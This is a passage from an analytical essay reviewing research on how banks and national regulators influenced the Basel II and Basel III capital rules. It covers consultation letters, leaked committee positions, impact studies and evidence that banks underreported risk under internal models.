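Dividing by the sum of the success scores instead tests whether a condition is necessary. Both conditions pass, scoring 1.0 and 0.93. Young reports a similar pattern for Basel II. Several conditions were necessary for influence, but none was sufficient alone. Only one combination was sufficient, and he calls it "highly fragile".

The scores are the researcher's judgments, and the results can depend on a single score. If the public's inattention in campaign B scored 0.6 instead of 0.2, the combination would drop from 0.87 to 0.68 and fail. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each added condition, so a study with many conditions and few decisions has no real examples of most combinations.

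### Counting proposals

Goldbach (2015) measured influence on Basel II more directly. He coded the positions of nine national and international actors and compared them with the final agreement. An actor scored 1 for supporting something the agreement included, −1 for promoting something it left out or openly rejecting something it included, and 0 for taking no position on an issue that the agreement also left out.

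One of his counts covers the three actors that made the most proposals.

| Actor | Proposals accepted | Proposals rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The accord rejected three in five of the banks' proposals, so it is hard to say that they dictated it. But the count gives every proposal the same weight, and the recognition of internal ratings was probably worth more to large banks than many smaller points together. In summarising the scoring rule, Goldbach also mentions no credit for keeping a provision out, which is often a lobbyist's aim.

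Goldbach concludes that banks did help shape the accord, through two kinds of coalition that operated at the same time. Politicians and firms joined within countries to protect national competitiveness, while internationally active firms and regulators worked together across borders for common rules. He also qualifies Lall's theory that whoever arrives first wins. National groups that arrive late can still succeed if they raise what he calls a "national fire alarm", because a committee that needs everyone's agreement cannot ignore a member that objects. This fits the concession on loans to small firms that Germany won after the second draft.

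### Basel III, provision by provision

After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took over the agenda for bank regulation. Lall treats the following two years as a natural comparison, because the same lobby group, the IIF, pressed similar demands in two different settings. In July 2009 the IIF told the G20 that new liquidity requirements would be "counterproductive", but in September the leaders called for them anyway, along with higher capital, a leverage ratio and a surcharge on the largest banks. Charles Dallara of the IIF complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". The Basel Committee issued its proposals in December and then worked out the details in closed subcommittees, where the banks had much more success.

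One of the two liquidity rules required banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a short period of stress, and the other required them to have enough stable long-term funding. In the table, "non-binding" means that the committee left a rule to supervisors' discretion instead of making it a fixed minimum.

| Provision | What the large banks asked for | What the committee had decided by June 2011 |
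|---|---|---|
| Minimum core capital | A small increase | From 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, plus a 2.5% buffer, complete by 2019 |
| Leverage ratio | A non-binding rule | Non-binding until at least 2018, at 3% |
| Short-term liquidity | A milder stress test and a wider definition of liquid assets | Both granted |
| Long-term funding | More credit for retail deposits and a non-binding rule | Both granted, non-binding until at least 2018 |
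| Surcharge on the largest banks | A non-binding rule | Non-binding by Lall's account; 1% to 2.5%, plus a possible further 1% to deter growth |

The evidence of influence is strongest for short-term liquidity. In April 2010 the IIF called the stress test "implausible" and asked the committee to count corporate bonds and covered bonds (bonds backed by a pool of loans) as liquid. In July the committee softened the test and accepted both types of bond, although other commenters or governments may have asked for the same changes.

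The entry for core capital is harder to call dilution. On a loan of 100 million with a risk weight of 100%, the old rule required 2 million of core capital, and the new one required 4.5 million plus a buffer of 2.5 million. According to Lall, the committee's proposal had promised "significantly higher" ratios, so there is no figure from which to measure a retreat. He compares the new rule with what he thinks it should have been. He points out that the ten largest banks had all held more than 9% before the crisis, and that Bank of England economists thought the new ratio should be at least twice as high. This is a reasonable way to assess whether the public lost, but it does not show that the banks changed the rule. His 2014 policy brief for Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme makes the result look weaker still, because it gives the minimum as "just 4.5 percent" and omits the buffer.

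The regulators did not believe the banks' economic argument either. In June 2010 the IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and eliminate more than nine million jobs. In August the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. The regulators settled on the modest increase a month later. Lall sees this as surrender to the banks, though governments worried about a weak recovery might have chosen the same increase.

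Lall published the table before the committee had finished Basel III, and its non-binding entries are now out of date. The leverage ratio and the long-term funding rule became minimum standards in 2018. In November 2011, the committee's final text on the surcharge made it an extension of the capital buffer, so a bank that falls short must limit its dividends and bonuses. The 2014 policy brief still listed the surcharge as non-binding. The banks did win years of delay and, on several points, lower numerical requirements.

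### Twenty-nine issues

Other scholars had described large concessions to the banks, but Basel III also introduced demanding new rules that the banks had strongly opposed. To examine this mixed record, Commain divided the reform into 29 policy issues. For each, he compared the committee's first proposal with the final rules that the committee and the European Union enacted, and recorded the direction and size of any change.

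He then used the letters that interest groups sent to consultations by the Basel Committee and the European Commission to work out what the groups had wanted. Software sorted the text by issue and scored its vocabulary as favouring or opposing strict rules, and he compared the scores with cases coded by hand. He counted a group as successful if the rule had moved in the direction it wanted.

For the fuzzy-set comparison, he considered ten possible conditions. Two described the lobbying group's displayed expertise and its ties to other groups. Four described the coalition against a strict rule: its size, how negative its letters were, how closely its members coordinated, and how much support it had outside finance. The other four described the issue: how complex the rule was, how novel it was, how much attention the public was paying, and how firmly political leaders had committed to stricter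 regulation.

Commain found that successful lobbying by European financial groups depended on strong collective action, which took several forms. Lobbying with strong collective action still failed without favourable circumstances that the groups could not control. Like Young, Commain found that combinations of conditions matter, although the two studied different negotiations and conditions.

Comparing many issues also helps in assessing Lall's account. The IIF was as well organised in July 2009, when the G20 ignored it, as in July 2010, when the Basel Committee accepted its requests on liquidity. Lall attributes the change to the forum, which had become closed and did not need approval from national legislatures. But by then public anger had also faded and economic growth had resumed. All of this happened within about a year, so we cannot tell from the Basel III episode alone which factor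 mattered most.

The volume of text in Commain's study can hide a limit of its design. Hundreds of letters may address one issue, but the issue has only one outcome, so every group on the winning side succeeds together. A bank that copied its association's letter gets the same result as the association that wrote it. The method identifies the circumstances in which groups succeeded, and Commain has to infer from those how the lobbying worked.

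### Who writes to financial regulators

For *Who Mobilizes?* (2012), Pagliari and Young collected 13,466 letters sent to 292 consultations between 1997 and 2012, mostly in the United States but also in Canada, Germany, Britain, the EU and international bodies. They compared finance with four other sectors. The first three rows below show shares of all letters, and the last two show shares of letters from business.

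| Senders | Finance | Health | Agriculture | Energy | Telecoms and media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 87% | 78% | 79% | 85% | 93% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 7% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 3% |
| Consumer groups | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Firms that the rule targets | 45% | 65% | 83% | 70% | 84% |
| Firms outside the sector | 25% | 16% | 11% | 19% | 5% |

Businesses sent most of the letters in every sector. In finance, more than half of the business letters came from firms that the rule did not directly target, including manufacturers and farmers. After September 2008, the share from outside the financial sector rose from 18% to 29%, and the share of all letters from non-governmental organisations rose from 2% to 9%. Consumer groups' share fell from 1.5% to 1%, even though theories of regulation predict that the public will get involved during a financial crisis.

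Pagliari and Young doubt that a wider range of businesses would keep the banks in check, because manufacturers depend on credit and often share the banks' short-term interests. Bank lobbies also speak on their customers' behalf. ISDA warned that American reforms could require $1 trillion in extra capital and liquidity from US companies. Congressman Barney Frank accused financial firms of "taking the end users in effect as hostages". In the later *Leveraged interests*, Pagliari and Young (2014) argue that support from other industries amplifies the influence of financial firms and that opposition weakens it.

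Few banks respond to the Basel Committee's consultations themselves. Chalmers counted 1,494 contributions between 2010 and 2014, nearly 40% of them from cross-border financial associations such as the IIF. Only 143 banks and similar firms wrote on their own behalf, fewer than one in 200 of the banks in the study, and most were rich and international. Small banks may have relied on their national associations to write for them.

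### What the letters miss

Researchers use letters because they are public, plentiful and easy to compare. Chalmers adds that after 2008 banks found it harder to veto a reform in private and had to argue over details through formal channels. This is probably true of the details, but it leaves out earlier contacts. *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (Lall 2014) stresses these contacts, in which financial firms sit on advisory panels, lend staff to rule-making bodies and help to assess whether a new standard is feasible before the first draft appears.

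For example, Dallara publicly asked in September 2009 for the leverage ratio to be non-binding, and the committee's first draft in December already described it as a "supplementary measure". Comparing that draft with the final rule would therefore miss the banks' success.

Letters are also poor evidence of what firms want. Suppose the banks in the earlier example, who asked for a risk weight of 50% and got 75%, would have been happy with 75% from the start. A researcher would record a compromise even though the banks got everything they wanted. Regulators can also overstate their position by proposing a tougher rule than they expect to keep, in which case a large retreat from the draft may do the public very little harm.

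Some important questions never reach a consultation. In July 2009 the IIF asked that any changes to capital rules stay within Basel II's risk-based approach, and the December proposals left the use of internal models intact. The Independent Community Bankers of America and the World Council of Credit Unions called for less reliance on these models in April 2010, but one committee member told Lall that the committee had made its decision almost a year earlier. A researcher who coded only the December proposals would have had no issue on which to record the large banks' success. *Rule omission, rule migration and the limits of financial industry power* (Chalmers and Malik 2026) examines lobbying that leads regulators to drop a rule, but even this approach requires a proposed rule to begin with.

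*The Power of Delay* (2021) argues that in countries where companies depend mainly on banks for finance, the state has to shape its policy around the banks' survival, whether or not they lobby. If so, some of what letter studies count as successful lobbying would have happened without the letters. The officials who make this policy also sit on the Basel Committee, where a regulator is more likely to oppose a rule if its country's largest banks do, according to *The political economy of financial regulation*.

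## Leaked positions of national bank regulators

The Basel Committee's members negotiate in private, and the banks' letters show what the banks wanted but not what each regulator argued for. *The political economy of financial regulation*, a May 2022 working paper by the economists Rainer Haselmann, Arkodipta Sarkar, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, uses leaks reported by the trade publication Risk.net to identify some of the positions that individual regulators took inside the committee. It compares them with the positions of each country's largest banks, its national champions.

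The version presented at a conference a year later, *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), had the same main figures. In May 2026, Sarkar's web page still listed the paper without a journal.

### Thirty issues and six regulators

The economists divided Basel II into eight issues and Basel III into 22. They covered regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and added the European Union for Basel III, for a total of 172 pairs of regulator and issue. They recorded only whether a regulator opposed a proposal. Where Risk.net did not report a position, they searched German parliamentary records, testimony by Federal Reserve officials, newspapers and Goldbach's coding of Basel II. If they still found nothing, they assumed the regulator had not opposed the proposal.

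Each bank received a score based on its consultation letters, from −2 if it wanted the proposal stopped to 2 if it strongly supported it. A bank that objected only to certain parts scored −1. No large bank supported any proposal, so their scores all fell between −2 and 0. The position of smaller banks came from the letters of banking associations.

On eight of the 30 issues, the champions of at least one country strongly opposed a proposal that another country's champions were indifferent to. The table separates these issues, where the rule affected champions unequally, from the rest.

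| Position of the country's champion | Cases | Cases in which the regulator opposed the proposal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, on an issue affecting champions unequally | 36 | 28 | 78% |
| Opposed, on any other issue | 83 | 8 | 10% |
| Did not oppose | 53 | 0 | 0% |

No regulator opposed a proposal that its champion accepted. When a champion did object, its regulator usually did not join it. In 83 of the 119 cases where champions objected, the economists found no sign that the regulator objected too. Regulators seem to have defended their banks mainly when foreign competitors stood to lose less.

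### What the fixed effects remove

Counts like these can mislead. If French regulators and French banks both object to most proposals, their positions will often match even if neither influences the other. Country fixed effects address this by comparing each regulator with its own average across all the issues. A badly drafted proposal can also draw objections from every bank and every regulator, so issue fixed effects compare regulators with one another on the same proposal. With both included, the estimate measures whether a regulator objects more than it usually does, and more than its peers do, when its champion objects.

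With both adjustments, the probability that a regulator opposed a proposal rose by 30 percentage points for each step of opposition by its champion. The paper describes this as a 30% increase. The estimate implies a rise of about 60 points for the two steps from indifference to strong opposition. The increase per step was 45 points on the eight unequal issues and 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on the other 22.

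Small banks had no measurable effect once the economists controlled for the champions' position. The small banks' position seemed to matter when considered alone, but only because it tended to resemble the champions'. The measure of small banks' position is also imprecise, because the national associations that supplied it, such as the French Banking Federation, also have large banks as members.

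Fixed effects cannot control for a cause that is specific to one country and one issue. German banks, for example, have long had low losses on property loans. A proposal that ignored this would give German banks and German regulators the same reason to object, even if neither had influenced the other.

### What the leaks can support

The 2022 abstract refers to "leaked voting records", although the paper reports that the committee has never taken a vote. The abstract on Sarkar's page now refers to "leaked records". The difference matters because positions in a body that decides by consensus vary widely in strength, yet a regulator that complained in a working group gets the same score as one that threatened to block the agreement. Each regulator also gets only one score per issue, even if it changed its position during the negotiations.

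The secrecy makes leaks valuable, since official statements hide disagreement. Davies (2025, *Basel consensus reforms under pressure by US banks*) observed that every member had recently backed a call to implement Basel III in full, although regulators were substantively divided over it. But leaks are selective, and the economists infer that Risk.net's sources were members of working groups or committee staff, who may have wanted to embarrass a country that was holding up a deal.

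Selective reporting could also produce some of the correlation. Risk.net's readers work in finance, and its journalists have most reason to ask what the German regulator thinks when German banks are angry. If a regulator opposed something its banks did not care about, the press might never have mentioned it, and the economists would have recorded no opposition. This may partly explain why the table contains no such cases.

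The result also depends on very few decisions. In *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, a discussion of an earlier version of the study, Koetter (2021) warned that the study had little variation. He also noted that it did not report how many banks counted as champions, and asked whether the French bank BNP Paribas was a champion for both France and the EU. The answer matters because the EU's champion was the only indifferent one on two of the eight unequal issues, the trading book and banks' support for shadow banks. Without the EU as a separate jurisdiction, only six unequal issues would remain.

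The study also covers only a few of the committee's members. It leaves out Switzerland, Canada and the Nordic countries because stricter rules at home made them less involved in the negotiations. Those countries would have been a useful test, since their regulators had reason to want tougher international rules whatever their banks thought.

### Speeches and Dombret's reversal

The economists used speeches from 2009 to 2016 to test whether regulators changed position after their banks objected. They give the number of speeches as about 2,000 in one place and 1,500 in another, and their main calculations use 1,439. Software grouped the words of the speeches into ten topics, two of which concerned financial regulation. For sentences on those two topics, the economists subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive words and divided by the total.

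Regulators spoke slightly more favourably about regulation when their champions objected less to the proposals then open for comment. A difference of one standard deviation in the champions' position changed the chance of a favourable speech by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. The tone of speeches on other subjects, such as growth, did not vary with the champions' position, so general economic gloom is less likely to explain the result.

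A second test compared speeches before and after each Basel III proposal. In the 2023 figures, the chance of a favourable speech fell by about 5 percentage points where the champion opposed the proposal, a borderline significant result. It fell by 9 or 10 points on the unequal issues, where the evidence was stronger.

The effects are small and the measure is crude. The software counted a sentence as negative even though it assured listeners that a liquidity rule would have "no deleterious, unintended consequences". A regulator's speeches were less than 5 percentage points more likely to be favourable when it had taken a favourable position in the committee, which is a weak link between two measures of roughly the same thing. The examples also contain mistakes. The working paper attributes one passage about bank capital to Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve, while the 2023 slides attribute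 it to Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England.

The paper's opening example is Andreas Dombret, then a member of the executive board of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and his position on the output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own models can push its total risk-weighted assets below the standard method's result. If the standard method gives 100 million and the floor is 75%, the bank must count at least 75 million, even if its models give 50 million. The economists quote Dombret calling output floors a "reasonable approach" in October 2015 and asking for no floor in November 2016.

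They added the words in square brackets, which misrepresent the sentence. In *Shaken but not stirred*, Dombret (2015) was defending the use of several kinds of rule at once, including risk-weighted ratios, liquidity rules and a leverage ratio. But he endorsed the floor a few lines later, saying it would "limit the problems that have emerged with internal models". So he did reverse his position, although the quotation does not show it.

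By November 2016 Dombret wanted to keep internal models for credit risk and opposed a general floor. In *"The new normal" in banking*, Dombret (2016) cited provisional studies suggesting that the reforms would raise total capital requirements significantly, which the committee's governors had promised to avoid. He argued that a floor would weaken the link between capital and risk, and that the leverage ratio could already limit the misuse of models. He also wanted the rules to recognise the low losses on German property loans.

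Germany's champion strongly opposed the floor, so the reversal fits the economists' account, but it also fits a regulator responding to new impact studies. The same speech contains some evidence that Dombret was not simply obeying the champion. He still wanted to replace banks' own models for operational risk with "an appropriate standard solution", although the economists' list shows that Germany's champion strongly opposed the standard method the committee had proposed. BVR, the association of Germany's cooperative banks, also criticized the floor, complaining in an industry paper of its "significant compliance costs" (BVR 2018).

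### Stability, private influence or shared information

A regulator might side with its champion to protect the public, because the failure of the largest bank would damage the whole economy, or because the bank has influence over the regulator. The economists tried to separate these motives by comparing countries. They argued that if regulators cared about domestic stability, champions should matter less to them in countries where small banks together hold a larger share of the market.

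They found no such difference. Each step of opposition by a champion made the regulator 29 percentage points more likely to oppose where small banks had a low share, and 27 points more likely where they had a high share. On the unequal issues, the link was stronger in countries with more small banks, at 66 points compared with 45. The economists concluded that private influence was the more likely explanation.

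I would be wrong to expect much from this test, in part because it divides six jurisdictions into two groups.

The market share of small banks is also a poor measure of how much harm a large bank's failure would do. A country can have hundreds of small banks and still suffer badly if its one very large bank fails, so a regulator who cared only about stability might protect a very large bank in either group. The economists concede that their analysis "cannot clearly differentiate" between the explanations.

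Their other evidence for private influence concerns the movement of staff between banks and regulators. William Dudley, for example, spent a decade at the investment bank Goldman Sachs before he led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists used the regulators' CVs to identify those who had worked at a large bank for more than five years. On the unequal issues, the tone of these regulators' speeches followed the champions' position more closely, by about a further 2.3 points for a typical difference. For regulators with ten years at a large bank, the extra effect was 2.9 points. Across all issues, the difference was not statistically significant.

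The abstract also says that former bankers drive the link between regulators and champions, but the test of this claim used only speeches, not the leaked positions behind the main result. Former bankers may follow the banks out of loyalty, or because they understand the banks' objections better. Governments that already sympathise with large banks may also be more likely to appoint former bankers. The economists did not examine the jobs that regulators took after leaving office, which would have come closer to testing whether regulators were privately rewarded.

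Regulators and banks may also have reached the same view separately. Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, argued that nobody knows the exact effects of a proposal in advance, and that a country's regulators and champion banks tend to receive similar information about it. He suggested an experiment to test whether regulators respond differently to the same information when it comes from a bank. Koetter asked whether regulators were simply learning from the consultation, which is meant to inform them. For example, if a rule threatened the business of continental European banks but hardly affected British and American ones, only the continental regulators would have new reason to object.

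The committee's charter does not forbid national interests either, as it asks members to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". In *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators*, former officials argued that membership had consistently served American interests. They had reason to emphasise the benefits because they were urging the second Trump administration to stay on the committee, but they evidently saw nothing improper in the US benefiting this way.

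### How unanimity lets one regulator weaken a rule

When a committee needs everyone's agreement, the existing rule stays in force until every member accepts a new one. Suppose the existing risk weight on a loan of 100 million is 50%, so that a bank needs 4 million of capital, and the committee proposes 100%, or 8 million. Five regulators would accept this, but the sixth will accept no more than 60%. The proposal would pass by majority vote, but under unanimity the five must choose between 60% and the old 50%, so they accept 60%, or 4.8 million of capital. The sixth regulator gets most of what it wants without persuading the others.

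This also suggests why unequal effects matter. If a rule costs every champion about the same, none falls behind its rivals, and regulators can all accept it. If the cost falls mainly on one country's banks, that country's regulator has a reason to oppose it. The economists report that American and British regulators opposed rules that hurt investment banks, while European regulators blocked higher capital requirements on lending.

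They judged that the committee had diluted 11 of the 30 proposals. By their account, it only delayed two of these, though for a long time, and substantially relaxed another two. In the other seven cases, by their account, it dropped the proposal or left the existing rule unchanged. The 11 included all eight of the unequal issues and three of the other 22.

Some of these judgments are doubtful. The economists recorded the output floor as dropped, although the committee adopted one in 2017. They also described the two Basel III liquidity rules as passing almost unchanged, although Lall documented concessions. Koetter added that earlier talks may already have shaped the first published drafts.

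The data cannot show how much of the dilution was due to unanimity, because the committee worked by consensus on all 30 issues and the economists had no comparable body with majority voting. Unanimity can also benefit firms other than large banks, as when Germany won its concession in Basel II for small firms rather than national champions.

Hoshi questioned whether dilution was bad. A regulator who resists a floor on internal models may be correcting a mistake, since standard risk weights can reward riskier lending, as they did under Basel I. Uniform rules can also push banks in different countries towards the same business model, which makes them more likely to fail together. In his view, unanimity protects that diversity and makes members more likely to implement agreed rules. The point about implementation is plausible, since an outvoted government would still have to write the rule into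 its own law.

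## Bank data on what internal models did to capital

Leaks and letters show who wanted a rule, but for internal models researchers can also measure how much the rule was worth to banks. Before Basel II took effect, supervisors asked banks to calculate how much capital the new rules would require. Afterwards, economists compared the risk banks reported before and after supervisors approved their models.

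### Forecasts before adoption

In October 2004 the four American bank regulators asked large institutions to estimate their capital requirements under the advanced approach, and 26 took part. One of the four, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported the results in *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006). In the table, Tier 1 capital is the better-quality part of a bank's capital, mostly shareholders' money.

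| Change in minimum requirement | All 26 banks together | Median bank |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital | −15.5% | −26% |
| Tier 1 capital | −22% | −31% |

Lall quotes the 15.5% and the 31% side by side, although the 15.5% is the fall in the total for all the banks and the 31% is the fall for the median bank on a narrower kind of capital. The total gives most weight to the largest banks and fell by less than the median, so the largest of the 26 probably gained less in proportion than the rest. Lall also cites the study for a possible fall of up to 20% in the capital of the American banking system, but the passage he refers to is about how far requirements on some loans might rise or fall over an economic cycle.

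The requirement fell by 74% for home equity credit lines and by 61% for other residential mortgages, but rose by 66% for credit card debt. The estimates came from good years, and few banks had made the downturn adjustment that Basel II required, so the requirements looked too low. Few banks could yet take full account of collateral and guarantees, which had the opposite effect. The regulators had not checked the banks' calculations and could not say which error was larger.

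The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision then ran its own exercise in 31 countries. The table shows the main changes from Basel I reported in its *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006). Large banks in the table are diversified, internationally active banks with more than 3 billion euros of Tier 1 capital.

| Banks | Standardised approach | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
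|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in the committee's member countries | +1.7% | −1.3% | −7.1% |
| Smaller, in the committee's member countries | −1.3% | −12.3% | −26.7% |
| Smaller, in eight countries outside the committee and Europe | +38.2% | +11.4% | −1.0% |

Lall compares a fall in capital of up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced approach with a rise of 1.7% for banks on the standardised approach, and concludes that the largest banks would gain a substantial advantage over smaller rivals. But the 26.7% figure comes from twelve smaller banks, and the 1.7% figure comes from large banks, none of which planned to use the standardised approach.

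Different banks supplied data for each approach, so the committee warned against comparing the columns. It made a fairer comparison using only banks that had calculated their requirements under two approaches. For large banks in member countries, the foundation version required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach, and the advanced version required 5.1% less than the foundation one. A large bank that needed 100 million under the standardised approach would therefore need roughly 87 million under the foundation version and 82 million under the advanced one. For smaller banks, the same two reductions were 8.1% and 6.6%. Lall is therefore right that models brought an advantage and that large banks gained somewhat more from them, but the gap is much narrower than he suggests. About a third of the banks would have saved nothing by moving from the standardised approach to the foundation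 one.

The committee wanted this gap, since the final accord aimed to give banks an incentive to adopt the advanced approaches, but the gap does not show who persuaded the committee. The table's last row fits the Reserve Bank of India's 2001 warning, and India was one of the eight countries. The committee attributed the increase mainly to some banks' holdings of government debt and their stakes in related companies, and cautioned that the sample might not be representative.

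In 2004 the committee had added a multiplier of 1.06 to credit-risk requirements under internal ratings, to offset a fall in capital caused by late changes to the accord. In May 2006, after seeing the new results, it decided not to raise the multiplier, reasoning that a strong economy had made the fall in capital look larger than it would normally be. Although it had promised in 1999 at least to maintain the overall level of capital, it accepted a forecast fall of 6.8% at large banks under the approaches they were most likely to use.

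### The American safeguards

One American regulator told the Senate Banking Committee that all the agencies had found the results of the 2004 study "unacceptable". The agencies postponed their draft rule in April 2005 and announced extra safeguards in September. The Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Announce Revised Plan for Implementation of Basel II Framework* (2005) lists these safeguards. No bank could begin a trial run before January 2008. Whatever its models produced, a bank's capital requirement could not fall below 95% of the old level in 2009, 90% in 2010 and 85% in 2011. The regulators also kept the American leverage ratio, which does not depend on risk weights.

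Small banks had objected too late in Basel but had more effect in Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Basel Accords*, regulators proposed amending Basel I for smaller banks, partly so that the new rules would not put them at a disadvantage. Congress ordered a review by its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose *Risk-Based Capital* (2007) supported going ahead with the new rules as long as the safeguards stayed. The GAO expected the rules to be compulsory for only about 11 banks, which held close to half of American banking assets.

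In July 2007 the regulators dropped one of the draft rule's safeguards, a 10% limit on the fall in total capital requirements across all the banks. The Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Reach Agreement on Basel II Implementation* (2007) does not give a reason. The regulators kept the three yearly floors and promised to publish a study of the new system after the second year. If the study found serious flaws, banks could not leave the third floor until the regulators had corrected them, although a supervisor that disagreed could release its own banks after publishing its reasons. The GAO found in a follow-up report that the regulators had not fully developed their plans for the study.

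To comply with the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed after the crisis, the FDIC (2011) announced a permanent floor that stopped banks using models from having a lower capital requirement than the general rules gave. American banks could therefore claim only part of the relief forecast in 2004, and only for a short time. Because of the timetable, Basel I still governed American commercial banks' loans when the mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 arrived. If large banks captured the drafting in Basel, they did not have the same control over American regulators.

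### What halving a default estimate does

Basel II, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006), includes an annex of illustrative risk weights, which anyone can reproduce from the accord's formula. For a corporate loan of 100 million under the foundation version, the bank supplies only the chance of default within a year. Supervisors assume that a default would cost 45% of the loan and that the loan has two and a half years to run.

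The formula first converts the bank's estimate into the default rate to expect in the worst year in a thousand. That rate is N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)], where PD is the bank's estimate, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R is the assumed correlation between borrowers, about 0.19 for a PD of 1% and 0.21 for a PD of 0.5%. The formula then multiplies this default rate by the 45% loss and subtracts the loss expected in an average year, which banks cover separately. Finally, it adds an allowance for the chance that the borrower's credit will weaken before the loan falls due.

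| Step | Estimate of 1% | Estimate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the worst year in a thousand | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss on such loans, per 100 million | 6.31 million | 4.40 million |
| After subtracting the expected loss | 5.86 million | 4.17 million |
| After the allowance for maturity | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |
| After the 1.06 multiplier | 7.83 million | 5.90 million |

Before the multiplier, the risk weights are about 92% for an estimated default probability of 1% and 70% for 0.5%. Halving the estimate cuts the required capital by a quarter, or about 1.9 million. The committee intended this cut for a borrower whose chance of defaulting really is 0.5%, but the bank gets the same cut if the true figure is 1% and its estimate is wrong.

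A supervisor would find it hard to tell these cases apart. Suppose the bank has 200 such borrowers and reports a 0.5% probability of default for each, so it expects one default a year. If the true probability is 1% and the defaults are independent, the bank will have one default or none in about two years out of five. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years is even less informative.

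### Reported risk after approval

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. All of them won approval to use internal ratings, but at different times from 2007 onwards, so the study could compare banks that had approval with banks still waiting for it. Reported risk, measured as risk-weighted assets divided by total assets, averaged 51.5% and fell by about 2.9 percentage points after approval. For the average bank, that was enough to raise its capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

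This is a fall of about 6% in risk-weighted assets, close to the 6.8% that the Basel Committee had forecast for large banks. The average fall is therefore not evidence of cheating. Mariathasan and Merrouche list four possible causes. Banks may have moved into safer assets, or the models may have correctly identified loans that Basel I had treated as too risky. The models may have contained mistakes, or banks may have chosen assumptions that lowered their capital requirements.

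Several results point to the last of these. Reported risk fell most at weakly capitalised banks, which have most to gain from a lower requirement. It fell less in countries with stricter external audits and more in countries where supervisors had many banks with models to oversee. Honest mistakes should not depend on how closely auditors and supervisors are watching. Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that later failed or needed a rescue. Reported risk rose beforehand, as one would expect, at those that did not use internal ratings. It stayed flat at those that did, and fell at the weakly capitalised ones among them.

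The main test counted a bank as weakly capitalised if its Tier 1 capital, as a share of total assets, was below a cutoff of one standard deviation above the average, which must include most of the sample. The result held when the cutoff was the average itself.

Other tests were less clear. When the economists controlled for the types of loans and liquid assets that banks held, the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant, though it remained at weakly capitalised banks. Few banks published such detail, so this test had only 148 yearly observations. Banks with the advanced version did not report a larger fall than banks with the foundation version. Bad loans did not rise at weakly capitalised banks after approval. The economists took this as a sign that these banks' models worked and that the low risk weights were deliberate, but conceded that weak banks might be slower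 to classify a loan as bad.

### German loans under two methods

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans from Germany, where supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time. For some years, the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standardised approach. Comparing the two within a bank controls for differences between banks, such as how badly the crisis hit them.

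In the 2016 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues reported that banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. In the worked example, an error of 0.5 points cut the capital required for the loan by a quarter. Loans under the models had lower risk weights than loans under the standardised approach, yet they defaulted more often. A recession could explain why defaults exceeded the estimates, but not why the supposedly safer loans did worse.

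The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their models, which suggests that their lending staff knew these borrowers were riskier. This is the best evidence against an honest mistake, because it compares what a bank told its supervisor with what it charged its customer. The 2022 version also finds that banks with more to gain underreported by more.

Behn and colleagues also concluded that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. At least for Germany, this supports Lall's view of who won more firmly than the impact studies do, but it does not support his view of why they won. A bank can underreport risk under a rule that supervisors wrote on their own initiative. Banks could also capture the drafting and then report honestly, because a formula can be too lenient even when its inputs are accurate. To link underreporting to capture, a researcher would need evidence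 that banks lobbied for the models with this room for underreporting in mind.

### Different banks, same loans

Another way to test the models is to compare the capital that different banks assign to the same assets. In a follow-up to the 2004 study, American regulators asked some participants how they rated certain large corporate loans that they shared. The capital that banks assigned to the same loan varied significantly, and some banks' figures were consistently lower than others'. The regulators then specified a type of mortgage with a given credit score and loan-to-value ratio, and the banks' capital requirements again differed materially. The OCC summary concludes that differences in data and methods mattered more than differences in what the banks owned.

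Mariathasan and Merrouche cite similar exercises by other regulators. Britain's Financial Services Authority found in 2010 that banks' models produced a wide range of capital requirements for the same portfolio. The Basel Committee found in 2013 that modelling choices were an important reason why market-risk weights differed. Also in 2013, the European Banking Authority attributed differences in risk weights partly to real differences between banks and partly to other factors.

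Two careful banks with little data on defaults could easily disagree, so a wide range does not show that anyone cheated. A pattern in which the same banks always come out lowest is more suspicious, but it could also reflect one optimistic choice, such as which years of data to use, and the rules allowed many such choices. The range undermines competitive equality, another of the committee's original aims, because two banks holding the same loan could need different amounts of capital.

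### Measurement by the regulated firm

Supporters of models have a reasonable case beyond the failings of Basel I. Models can also raise capital requirements, as they did for credit cards in the American study. If one bank lends mainly to safe borrowers and another mainly to risky ones, their risk weights should differ, and this accounts for some of the variation that critics complain about.

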